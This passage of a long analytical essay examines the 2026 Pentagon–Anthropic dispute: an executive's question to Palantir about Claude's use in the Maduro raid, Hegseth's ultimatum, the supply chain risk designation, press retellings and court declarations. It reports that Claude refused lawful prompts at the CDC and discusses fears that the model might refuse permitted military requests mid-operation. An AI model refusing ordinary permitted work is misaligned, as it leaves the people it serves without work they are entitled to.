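The threat became specific on 16 February, when a senior Pentagon official said Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). As officials then described it, the designation would require every company that did business with the military to certify that it did not use Claude in its own work. The senior official admitted that untangling the military from Claude would be painful and promised to "make sure they pay a price" for forcing the Pentagon's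 hand. That sounds more like a penalty for refusing terms than a precaution against a dangerous product.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, was the first named official to comment. He told several outlets that the relationship with Anthropic was "being reviewed" and that partners must "be willing to help our warfighters win in any fight". He did not mention Maduro or Palantir in his statement. The officials who tied the review to the question all spoke anonymously, including the one who told Fox News that "given Anthropic's behavior" many senior officials were starting to see the company as a supply chain risk.

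By 17 February, Albergotti was reporting "hazy threats" to bar subcontractors, such as Palantir, from using Anthropic's models. Palantir had reported the question and now risked losing Claude because of it. On 23 February, Bloomberg Government described the concern more mildly, as doubt about whether Anthropic supported the Pentagon's aims.

### The meeting of 24 February

The contract talks were deadlocked when Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth brought much of his senior staff. Axios named Michael, Parnell, Hegseth's deputy Steve Feinberg, the under secretary for acquisition and the Pentagon's top lawyer. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended with Amodei and later described the meeting in a sworn declaration, which the government did not dispute before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

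According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe, insecure or vulnerable to compromise.

He brought up Maduro. According to Axios, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir and said the company's red lines had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work or caused a problem for anyone in the field.

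Amodei also told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation its executive had asked about. Lin's order treats this as undisputed. Amodei probably said it at the meeting, because the paragraph Lin cites from Heck's declaration comes directly after Heck's account of that meeting. The order does not name the operation. If it was the raid on Caracas, and Amodei did say this at the meeting, he answered Hegseth's complaint directly three days before Hegseth's deadline.

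A senior Defense official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source told Axios that it was cordial and nobody raised their voice. It ended with an ultimatum for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its products by about five o'clock on Friday 27 February. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Hegseth's alternative was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more ventilators and vaccines. Using it against Anthropic would have forced the company to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

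On 25 February the Pentagon asked its suppliers to work out how much they relied on Claude, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the first step towards blacklisting.

Amodei replied publicly the next day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and denied that Anthropic had ever objected to particular operations. But he kept the two restrictions, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to drop them. He was claiming the right to set limits that a customer accepts in advance, which he distinguished from judging each operation as it happens.

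He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. But a military can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, and Michael says roughly that combination alarmed him. This reply is weaker if the concern was sabotage, because it would have been odd for Hegseth to consider compelling Anthropic's staff to adapt a model if he really feared they might poison it.

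Parnell wrote on X that day that the Pentagon only wanted to stop Anthropic "from jeopardizing critical military operations". Michael, also on X, accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to personally control the US military. The deadline passed without an agreement, and President Trump and Hegseth took action against the company on the 27th.

### Who was supposed to call whom

Hegseth's phrase about "veto power" came out of the contract talks. Michael said on All-In that the existing terms even barred the military from using Claude to move a satellite. To test those terms, he put scenarios to Anthropic. The company offered an exception for one involving a Chinese hypersonic missile, then another for a drone swarm. Michael concluded that he could not continue this way because nobody can predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that an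 AI company can't sell to the Department of War and not "let it do Department of War things".

One conversation from these talks became almost as notorious as the question about Maduro. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dated it to early December. Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them, and asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, and that this outraged Michael. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract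 would have allowed missile defence.

The story changed as people retold it:

- In a Washington Post report carried as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting had taken place "last month", meaning January. A defence official characterised Amodei's reply as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called.
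- On All-In in March, Michael said that some 20 people were in the room and that Amodei told him, "just call me if you need another exception".
- In a sworn declaration of 24 March, which Lin quotes, Michael gave the date as 4 December 2025. He said "Anthropic leadership" had expressed that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the red lines. The passage does not mention a missile or name Amodei.

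The December date is better supported, since Michael swore to it and Albergotti's sources gave roughly the same date. What Amodei said is harder to establish. According to AIChief, Heck swore that neither she nor any other Anthropic employee had ever said the company wanted a role in approving operations. Michael replied on X that she had not been in the room, which is a fair reason to give her denial less weight.

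Michael's own podcast account supports Anthropic's position on the hypersonic missile scenario. If the company had already agreed to an exception for it, no officer would have needed to call anyone. "Another exception" would then mean some future use that neither side had thought of. Amodei may have meant to assure the Pentagon that the list could grow, but Michael took him to mean that a commander would have to call Anthropic during an attack.

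Michael also has a point about the phone call. A contract that makes a military call the company in an emergency is a bad one, even if the company always says yes, and the usual fix is better drafting. But Amodei's willingness to discuss exceptions is weak evidence that Anthropic demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain", as Michael later said it had. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic sought to restrict that chain beyond its usage policies.

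When Palantir's report arrived in January, Michael already believed that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to ask its permission. Now someone at Anthropic was asking about a raid that had already taken place. The Pentagon might not have noticed the same question from another supplier. In February, a Pentagon official gave Albergotti the department's general objection: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

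Anthropic's political disputes with the administration also made it easier to view the question with suspicion. In October David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favour. Anthropic had also backed a safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws. In January Amodei compared the administration's policy on chip exports to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Steven Feldstein, who studies the use of AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".

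### From a question to troops in danger

No official laid out the whole argument against Anthropic in one place, but their statements fit together roughly like this:

1. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid.
2. The question meant that Anthropic disapproved.
3. If Anthropic disapproved, the company or its model might refuse the next time.
4. The refusal could come in the middle of an operation.
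5. Relying on Anthropic therefore put troops in danger.

That someone asked is likely, even though the public evidence is mostly second-hand and Anthropic disputes the published accounts.

The best evidence of disapproval is the Palantir executive's alarm. He is the only person in the chain known to have heard the question, and he had little to gain by making trouble for Anthropic because Palantir's own products relied on Claude. It would also not be surprising if someone at Anthropic had made a critical remark, since a source told Axios that the company had to deal with disquiet among its engineers about working with the Pentagon. But no official has quoted any criticism of the raid, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. His assurance doesn't show what a colleague felt in January. However, the Pentagon was trying to predict what Anthropic would do, and the chief executive's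 position is better evidence of that than an employee's tone of voice.

The argument is weakest where it moves from disapproval to refusal, partly because it doesn't distinguish a refusal by the company from one by the model. A refusal by the company would be a decision made by people. Anthropic had turned down government work on principle, as it did in September with contractors for federal law enforcement, but it did so in advance and based on limits it already had. Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use its executive had questioned. Amodei had also offered more than once to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which a company trying to exploit a customer's dependence would be unlikely to do.

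Claude could refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a real example in court, the prompts that Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin's order does not describe the prompts, but they may have been about dangerous diseases. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about these, and a model built for the general public may be too cautious to answer. The case shows that Claude can block lawful government work when nobody intends it to, and an unintended refusal would hinder a soldier waiting for an answer as much as a deliberate one.

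But the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and an email in Anthropic's correspondence with Michael called the problem "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with the repair. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

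The bigger difficulty is that the refusals came from how Anthropic had built the commercial product, not from what anyone there thought of the agency. Likewise, whether Claude Gov refused a military task would not depend on whether an executive liked the Maduro raid, so a question put to Palantir is almost no evidence about this risk. The Pentagon would learn more by testing the model, as it already did before approving each version.

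Military planners told Albergotti that they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then losing the use of its product during an operation because of some requirement imposed on them. As a rough precedent, Albergotti recalled that Elon Musk had reportedly cut off access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. But Musk's company runs Starlink's network itself, while Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. In an April court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that it had no "kill switch". It could complain about a breach of contract or decline to supply the next model, but both take time. Only someone at Palantir, the cloud provider or the Pentagon could turn Claude off during a raid over a breach of the usage policy.

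The Starlink story also raises a problem with the Pentagon's remedy. One of the suppliers the Pentagon was bringing in was Musk's AI company, xAI, which had agreed to "all lawful uses." If Starlink shows that an owner may change his mind during a battle, a lawful-use clause does not protect against that.

A refusal by the model is a more realistic danger in mid-operation. A deployed version of Claude does not change, so it keeps any tendency to refuse that its training left in it, and an officer in a crisis may type something that no tester thought of. Testing makes a refusal less likely but can't rule it out, and the same is true of every large language model, including the ones that could replace Claude. The government nonetheless kept emphasizing the company's motives. In May its lawyers were still arguing that Anthropic "might pull the plug at any time" over its "ideological" views, as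 Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it.

The Pentagon was right to worry about depending on one model. Claude was the only one in use for the military's most sensitive work, and if it failed during a raid, people could die. The obvious remedy is a second supplier, which works whatever Anthropic's executives think about Venezuela. Michael sought several. He asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a solution "if this thing goes sideways", and told All-In that he wanted every company on the same terms because he needed redundancy. Depending on Claude made any failure more serious without making Anthropic more likely than another supplier to cause one.

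The military's conduct suggests that it did not expect Claude to fail it. According to WBUR (2026), US forces reportedly used Anthropic's AI in the air attack on Iran one day after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A week later, Ma reported that they were still using it in the war, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. This is not conclusive, because commanders may have had no replacement ready and had to accept a risk they disliked. But if so, they accepted it in a much larger operation than the one in Caracas.

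### How much the question changed

Michael called the question the "trigger point", and several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange had led to the rupture. Officials told Fox News that the restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were not at the centre of the dispute, and Michael said the same on All-In. He said his real worry was that Anthropic might shut off the military's system "at a moment of need" or tamper with it.

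The ultimatum does not fit very well with the idea that Hegseth's main fear was losing Claude in mid-operation. If it was, one would expect him to demand a guarantee of continued service, or a long notice period before Anthropic could withdraw. Instead he demanded the "all lawful uses" clause, which the Pentagon had been asking for since the autumn. The clause would have removed Anthropic's most obvious legal grounds for objecting to a use, but it would not have made Claude any less likely to refuse a prompt. According to Heck, Michael's fear that the company might disrupt the military never came up in the negotiations. Amodei offered something close to a guarantee of service in his statement, writing that Anthropic's models would remain available on its proposed terms "for as long as required".

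Most of the dispute predates the raid. By 3 January the talks had already stalled over the clause, and Michael had left the December meeting convinced that the company wanted to be consulted during emergencies. Even if nobody at Anthropic had said anything to Palantir, the two sides would still have argued over the same two restrictions.

Some officials may also have welcomed the quarrel. A source familiar with the dynamics told Axios that Anthropic had long exasperated senior defence officials, who were glad of the chance "to pick a public fight". In the Post's report, a person familiar with the military's work with AI companies claimed that the administration and the Republicans wanted to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all". Michael denied that politics was behind the dispute, asking on the podcast why he would have spent three months negotiating with the company if he had simply wanted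 it out. That is a reasonable defence of his own motives, but not necessarily of the motives of everyone above him.

The question's main effect was probably on how officials talked about the dispute. An argument over contract language is hard to explain to the public, and many people thought Anthropic's two restrictions sounded reasonable. It was much easier to criticize a company that seemed to balk after American troops had risked their lives. On 13 February the senior official moved directly from the question to the risk of jeopardizing "warfighters in the field", and Parnell was still using much the same language on 26 February.

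It is harder to say whether the Pentagon would have gone as far as the supply chain label without the question. It might have only cancelled the contract, as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought it should. But Michael kept trading drafts with Amodei for weeks after he learned of the question, so the alarm he describes was not enough by itself to end the talks.

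## How news outlets and commentators read the question

Within a week of the first reports, some writers described Anthropic's question to Palantir as a complaint. The officials who disclosed the question had mostly said that someone asked whether the military used Claude, and had then given their own opinion of what that implied. Many writers who retold the story relied on earlier articles, so readers can compare the retellings with those articles.

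### From "asked" to "raised concerns"

Six reports from February show the range of coverage. Axios and Scientific American published one each. Christou (2026) covered the story for the Guardian in *US Military Used Anthropic's AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*, and Gioino (2026) wrote about the dispute for Fortune in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a Washington Post article, *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published a commentary, *The Cost of Conscience* (2026).

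| Report | What Anthropic did | Source for it | Who read disapproval into it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christou, 14 February | No mention of a question | The Wall Street Journal's first report | Nobody |
| Axios, 15 February | An executive reached out "to ask whether" the military had used Claude | A senior administration official | The official, in a quotation |
| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 19 February | Anthropic reached out "to raise concerns" about how the military had used Claude | Axios | The centre, citing Axios |
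| Scientific American, second half of February | An executive reached out "to ask whether" the military had used Claude | Apparently Axios | Nobody directly, though it mentions alarm at the Pentagon |
| Gioino, 21 February | Anthropic "reportedly raised concerns"; further down, an official reached out "to question how Claude was used" | The Hill | Gioino in her first sentence, then the Palantir executive |
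| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 22 February | An executive discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, "asking whether" the military had used Anthropic's tools | A senior defence official | The Palantir executive, according to that official |

Christou worked from a version of the Journal's story that didn't mention Anthropic's question. But he put the 83 deaths reported by Venezuela's defence ministry next to Anthropic's public ban on using Claude for violence. His readers therefore had reason to expect Anthropic to be unhappy before they heard that it had asked anything, and the same contrast may have influenced how later writers read the question.

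The NYU centre's version contains the most errors. It put the question after the Journal's report of 13 February, when most accounts place it in January. This makes Anthropic seem to be reacting to bad publicity. Anthropic had also told Axios that its talks with the Pentagon were about "a specific set of Usage Policy questions", but the centre presented this as the company's description of its conversation with Palantir. A reader would think Anthropic had admitted discussing its policy with Palantir, when it had denied discussing specific operations with partners, except in technical talks. The centre did add that the exact nature of the conversation was unconfirmed.

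The centre's phrase "raise concerns" may have come from a later Axios article, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published the same day, which reported that the Pentagon "claims an Anthropic executive raised concerns". If so, the centre left out the word "claims".

Officials themselves had begun to use stronger language. On 13 February one told Axios that the question suggested Anthropic "might not approve". By 22 February an administration official was telling the Post that Anthropic had "expressed concern over the Maduro raid", which the official called a serious problem for the Pentagon. The Post printed this next to the other official's account of a question and followed it with Anthropic's denial. A writer who reported "concerns" in late February could therefore have been accurately repeating some officials' claims, but none of those officials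 had offered new evidence of what Anthropic's executive said.

In March, news outlets were still publishing both versions. Metz (2026) wrote in the New York Times, in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the Journal had reported on 15 February that Anthropic "raised concerns with Palantir". On the day Metz's guide appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic "asked Palantir if its AI was used". According to SAN's account of the Journal's reporting, an employee asked how the military had deployed the model. The Journal ran more than one article on the dispute and may have used both descriptions.

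Other retellings added details. Axios wrote that the executive had "reached out", while IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* described a "phone call" that undid much of the goodwill between the two sides, though the writer conceded that the question "sounds reasonable enough on paper". Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to Anthropic's position, wrote on 24 February that "according to the reporting so far" the company was concerned that the military had used Claude outside its terms of service. This contradicted the available reporting, in which a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied. Emil Michael made a claim similar to Pirate Wires' on a podcast, but that was ten days later.

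Some writers also misreported Anthropic's denial. Scientific American wrote that the company disputed that "the outreach was meant to signal disapproval", which wrongly implies that it admitted the outreach. Fowler, Dicker and Zhang wrote in the newsletter International Intrigue that Anthropic "denies making any such enquiries", which overstates the denial, because Anthropic's statement made an exception for technical discussions.

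Axios, Fox News and the Post presented disapproval as an interpretation by officials or by the Palantir executive. Harici's *Pentagon reevaluates Anthropic partnership after Claude AI reportedly used in Maduro raid* attributed the view that the inquiry was "signaling a potential disapproval" to the official who spoke to Axios, and Fowler and co-writers wrote that the Pentagon "presumably" took it that way. The NYU centre, Gioino, Metz and Pirate Wires described Anthropic itself as concerned. Each hedged with a phrase such as "reportedly" or "according to Axios", which can still mislead when the earlier report made a weaker claim.

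The stronger wording, that Anthropic had objected to the raid, also suited both its supporters and its critics. Gioino's headline praised a "principled stand" against using AI for "warlike purposes", and the NYU centre wrote about the cost of conscience. An objection to a deadly raid supported these accounts better than an employee's question at a meeting did. It also supported the view that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. So the fact that sympathetic and hostile writers both said Anthropic objected is weak evidence that it did.

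### Whether anyone at Anthropic was uneasy

The wording of press reports can't show what people at Anthropic thought about the raid. There is some other evidence of their views, but most of it is about military work in general.

Many articles implied that Anthropic was uneasy by quoting its public usage policy, which bans facilitating violence and, as SAN noted, restricts "battlefield management applications". The policy is poor evidence of unease because the Pentagon had less restrictive terms. Gioino wrote that Anthropic had banned "lethal" and "kinetic" military uses, so any direct role for Claude in the gunfire would probably break the contract. But by the time of the raid, only two restrictions still applied, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

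Dario Amodei's published worries are better evidence, because he runs the company and wrote them himself. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared a little over two weeks after Hegseth's directive of 9 January. In a passage on swarms of AI-enabled drones, he warned of "democratic governments turning them against their own people to seize power". He was writing about a government's power over its own citizens, and about weapons that, in the Post's view, are probably many years away, whereas in the Maduro raid American soldiers seized a foreign leader.

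Amodei had said that Anthropic would support national defence except in ways that would make the United States "more like our autocratic adversaries", according to Scientific American. Someone who thought the Caracas raid was lawless could apply that exception to it, but nobody has reported that Amodei did.

The most direct evidence comes from a source who told Axios about unease among Anthropic's engineers over working with the Pentagon. This makes it quite likely that some employees disliked the raid once they heard that Claude might have been involved. Albergotti noted that the raid came during a revival of activism in Silicon Valley over the government's use of its products. But the source was describing engineers' views of Pentagon work in general, and most accounts say an executive or official spoke to Palantir.

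Unease among the staff could also explain the question, even if the person who asked it did not disapprove. An executive whose engineers want to know whether their model helped to bomb Caracas has a good reason to find out, and may hope to reassure them. This explanation is speculative, but no more so than the Pentagon's interpretation.

However, a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its policy in every case. That makes a complaint about a breach of contract less likely, but people can still be uncomfortable with a use their contract allows. It is also unclear when the company became confident. If that happened after it talked to Palantir, the person who asked could have been worried in January and satisfied by February.

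Anthropic also said repeatedly that it was "committed to using frontier AI in support of U.S. national security". A company threatened with the loss of a $200 million contract would say this whatever its employees felt. Its earlier conduct is more persuasive, because a company opposed to military operations in principle would be unlikely to have been the first to put its models on classified networks. But Albergotti observed that Anthropic had several times appeared to sacrifice its economic interests for its ideals, so its financial interest in military work isn't conclusive either.

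Some people at Anthropic were probably uneasy about working with the military, and a few may have been uneasy about this raid. The evidence that the question to Palantir expressed their unease is much weaker, and is mainly the impression the Palantir executive reportedly formed. According to Albergotti, Palantir avoids on principle controlling how the US government uses its technology. An executive used to that approach might hear an objection in a question that people at Anthropic considered normal.

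### Whether a supplier should ask

Many commentators thought the feelings of Anthropic's executive mattered less than whether a supplier should be involved in such matters at all. Axios wrote on 19 February that Hegseth wanted access to AI models "with no questions asked". Axios presumably meant the phrase loosely, but some of the arguments against Anthropic, if sound, would justify access with literally no questions asked.

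Albergotti compared AI companies to a fighter jet maker, which may warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. Albergotti thought Anthropic's attitude reflected a "paternalistic" belief, returning to Silicon Valley, that outsiders cannot understand a technology well enough to direct its use.

The jet comparison is a fair challenge to Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, which the company defended largely on grounds of reliability. If the problem is Claude's mistakes, one could argue that Anthropic should describe them and let commanders decide. But the comparison gives little reason not to ask afterwards what happened. If pilots had just flown a jet past its limit, the maker would have good reason to ask how it held up, because the answer would help it build the next one.

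The comparison also assumes that the maker knows where the limit is. A pilot can read the G force from an instrument, but an officer has no instrument that shows when a summary of intercepted messages has left out the important one. The Post made the related point that AI systems can be deployed in many ways their designers did not foresee. A company selling such a product can put less in the manual than an aircraft maker can, and needs to learn more from its customers. The restriction on surveillance fits the comparison even less well, because Anthropic would object even if Claude could monitor Americans very reliably.

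Albergotti's second example was Elon Musk's reported decision to cut off Starlink during a Ukrainian operation, while soldiers were relying on it. Anthropic's executive, by contrast, asked about the Maduro raid after it was over, and no official has claimed that Claude stopped working during it. The Starlink example is a good argument against letting suppliers cut off service mid-battle, but it does not show that they should avoid asking questions. A supplier that can ask what its customer is doing is less likely to act on a guess.

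Others objected to a supplier having a "veto". A writer in Fortune (2026) argued on 12 March that "we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine", and said that a software company's veto over operational decisions would have no precedent. Thayer (2026) made the same case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the federal appeals court in Washington.

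Thayer argued that officials answer to the president and the public for how the country fights, while a company answers to its owners. He also argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Both points are reasonable objections to some contract terms. But Anthropic's executive reportedly only asked about the raid after it had succeeded, which is not a veto because it was too late to stop anything.

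Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". To use that freedom sensibly, a company needs to know how its product is being used. If Anthropic may refuse to renew a contract because it dislikes how the military uses Claude, it is hard to see why it may not ask about that use first.

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, told the Post that anything a company gives the Defense Department is "likely going to be used to help kill people", and that a company worried about unlawful acts by this administration "should just not work with them". On this view, Anthropic should have decided whether to accept such uses before signing and had no need to ask later. That advice is clear for a company that objects to all military violence, but less helpful to one that accepts most military work and wants to exclude two kinds of it.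 Such a company can't tell from the deaths in Caracas alone whether the military respected its limits.

Suppliers have also placed terms on military use before. The Post reported that firms had obtained contract clauses that limited the government to lawful uses of their technology and protected the firms from liability for unlawful ones. Such clauses are far weaker than a veto, but a company relying on one would also need some idea of how the government had used its technology.

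The better case for asking is that Anthropic needed to know how the military used Claude. Its usage policy was a contract, and it could not see what military users typed. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that private companies struggle to enforce such contracts because a violation may not be obvious. He was discussing OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out "intentionally" using the company's systems to spy on Americans at home. To prove a breach of that clause, OpenAI would have to learn both what the Pentagon did and what it intended. Rozenshtein added that even after a breach, the most a supplier can do is cancel the service and sue for damages.

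The restriction on autonomous weapons raises the same difficulty. Peter Asaro gave Scientific American the example of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to produce long lists of targets for a person to approve. Whether such a system stays within a rule requiring human supervision depends on how carefully that person checks the list. A supplier cannot learn this from its contract or a newspaper report. It would have to ask someone who had seen the system in use, and might still not get a reliable answer.

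Rinehart (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* that the raid gave Anthropic "good reason to ask". President Trump had said the lights of Caracas went out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described coordinating more than 150 aircraft. Rinehart thought anyone at Anthropic who was paying attention would wonder whether Claude had played a part. He considered the question normal even though he agreed with the Pentagon that the state should decide which lawful military uses to make of AI. He objected to the Pentagon's retaliation against a company that refused the new terms.

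Secrecy is a more serious objection to the question than either of Albergotti's comparisons. Michael complained that the answer was classified, and even confirming that the military used Claude might reveal something to an adversary. This is a reason for Palantir not to answer, or to answer only someone with the right clearance and a need to know. It would be a reason not to ask only if asking were likely to draw out a secret, which depends on the setting. An engineer asking in an ordinary email could pose much more danger than a cleared executive asking at a secure meeting, which would pose little. It isn't clear from the public accounts which is closer to what happened.

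An objection goes further than a question because it puts pressure on the customer, but the customer still decides. The Pentagon could have listened to a complaint about Caracas and ignored it. It could also sensibly have considered such a complaint when choosing future suppliers. Albergotti argued this when he wrote that Anthropic should not be surprised if the government looked elsewhere. But he called the Pentagon's threats out of proportion, because they could effectively force companies to work with the government.

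Asking can also be a step towards blocking, since a company has to find out whether a customer has broken its terms before it can enforce them. The Pentagon could reasonably see this danger, but it could deal with it by restricting what a supplier does with the answer. In June a presidential memorandum barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on unless the government approved first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. As she describes it, the rule would forbid a supplier from doing what Musk reportedly did with Starlink but would still let it ask Palantir about a raid.

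## How the question became part of the case for blacklisting Anthropic

President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced the blacklisting of Anthropic on 27 February, and neither mentioned a question to Palantir. At 3:47 p.m., a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

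About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this wider ban, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

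Hegseth claimed that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the US military. He had also spoken of "veto power" on 24 February, when he was discussing the contract terms, and neither he nor Trump wrote about an operation that Anthropic had questioned. His claim may not have been a reference to the raid, though someone who had followed the news about Maduro might read it that way.

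Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. He relied on a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, plant something harmful in it or otherwise subvert it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CBS News reported that no American company had received such a designation before, and compared it to measures against the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei in Trump's first term.

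### The four-page memo

Emil Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. According to Lin's order, the memo was the only analysis behind the designation.

Much of it is about technology. Michael wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it felt that its "redlines" had been crossed. He then explained how the company had gone from a "potentially manageable" negotiating problem to "an unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons:

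1. Anthropic insisted on terms of service that would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. During the negotiations it claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. In the final weeks it used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. "During a time of active military operations", Anthropic's leadership "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems".

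Michael wrote that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted" under its existing contract with the prime contractor. So in this part of the memo he holds the questioning itself against Anthropic. He does not accuse the company of enforcing a restriction or of trying to stop the military from using Claude.

Michael may have thought the permission made the questioning worse. If a supplier agrees to a use and then challenges it, the customer has some reason to wonder whether the supplier will keep to the agreement. But the permission also means that Anthropic's restrictions did not hinder the military on that occasion, which weakens the first reason on his list. He described the questioning as having "further compounded" a hostile posture.

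In papers he filed with the court, Michael wrote that during the negotiations an Anthropic executive had questioned the "propriety" of a "potential use" of the company's software in a sensitive overseas operation. This wording implies that the executive asked whether the use was right, a stronger claim than Michael made on the All-In podcast, where he said the executive had asked whether the military used Claude in the Maduro raid.

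The government's official record of its decision contains nothing written in January or February that shows Palantir's report alarmed the Pentagon's leaders. One might expect some trace if they had been as alarmed as Michael told the podcast. Lin noted in the order that the Pentagon had identified no potential supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. A vendor's background report on the company, dated 26 February, contains no evidence of the risks Michael described. Michael did mention "the threat environment" and the need for trust in one of his emails to Amodei, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

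Michael later swore that the department had no duty to share its national security concerns with private companies. That could explain why he did not raise them with Amodei, but it does not explain the lack of an internal note. Officials may have discussed the matter only in person, or kept a classified document out of the record. The question may also have seemed more important once Michael had to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced.

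On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Settling the dispute over restrictions would not have changed what an executive had already said to a contractor, so if Michael was prepared to sign a new contract, he probably did not think the questioning alone made Anthropic too dangerous to work with. However, he swore that the talks were consistent with the designation because the Pentagon would consider any new information that might justify changing it.

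The Pentagon also kept using Claude after the designation, including in Iran, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). Gizmodo reported that when a CNBC host later asked Michael why he had not immediately removed a genuine supply chain risk, he said it would take time. That is reasonable for software already built into other systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a Pentagon memo published by CBS News allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative.

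### What Michael and Heck swore

Anthropic sued on 9 March. In a declaration eight days later, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a vendor that supplied the Pentagon with "operational support software". The memo had attributed the questioning to "Anthropic leadership", which sounds more like a company position than one executive's remark.

In the same paragraph, Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He seems to have offered the comment as evidence of motive. But the comment points to a shutdown only if the executive spoke for the company's leaders, they objected strongly enough to endanger troops, and they had some way of reaching the model.

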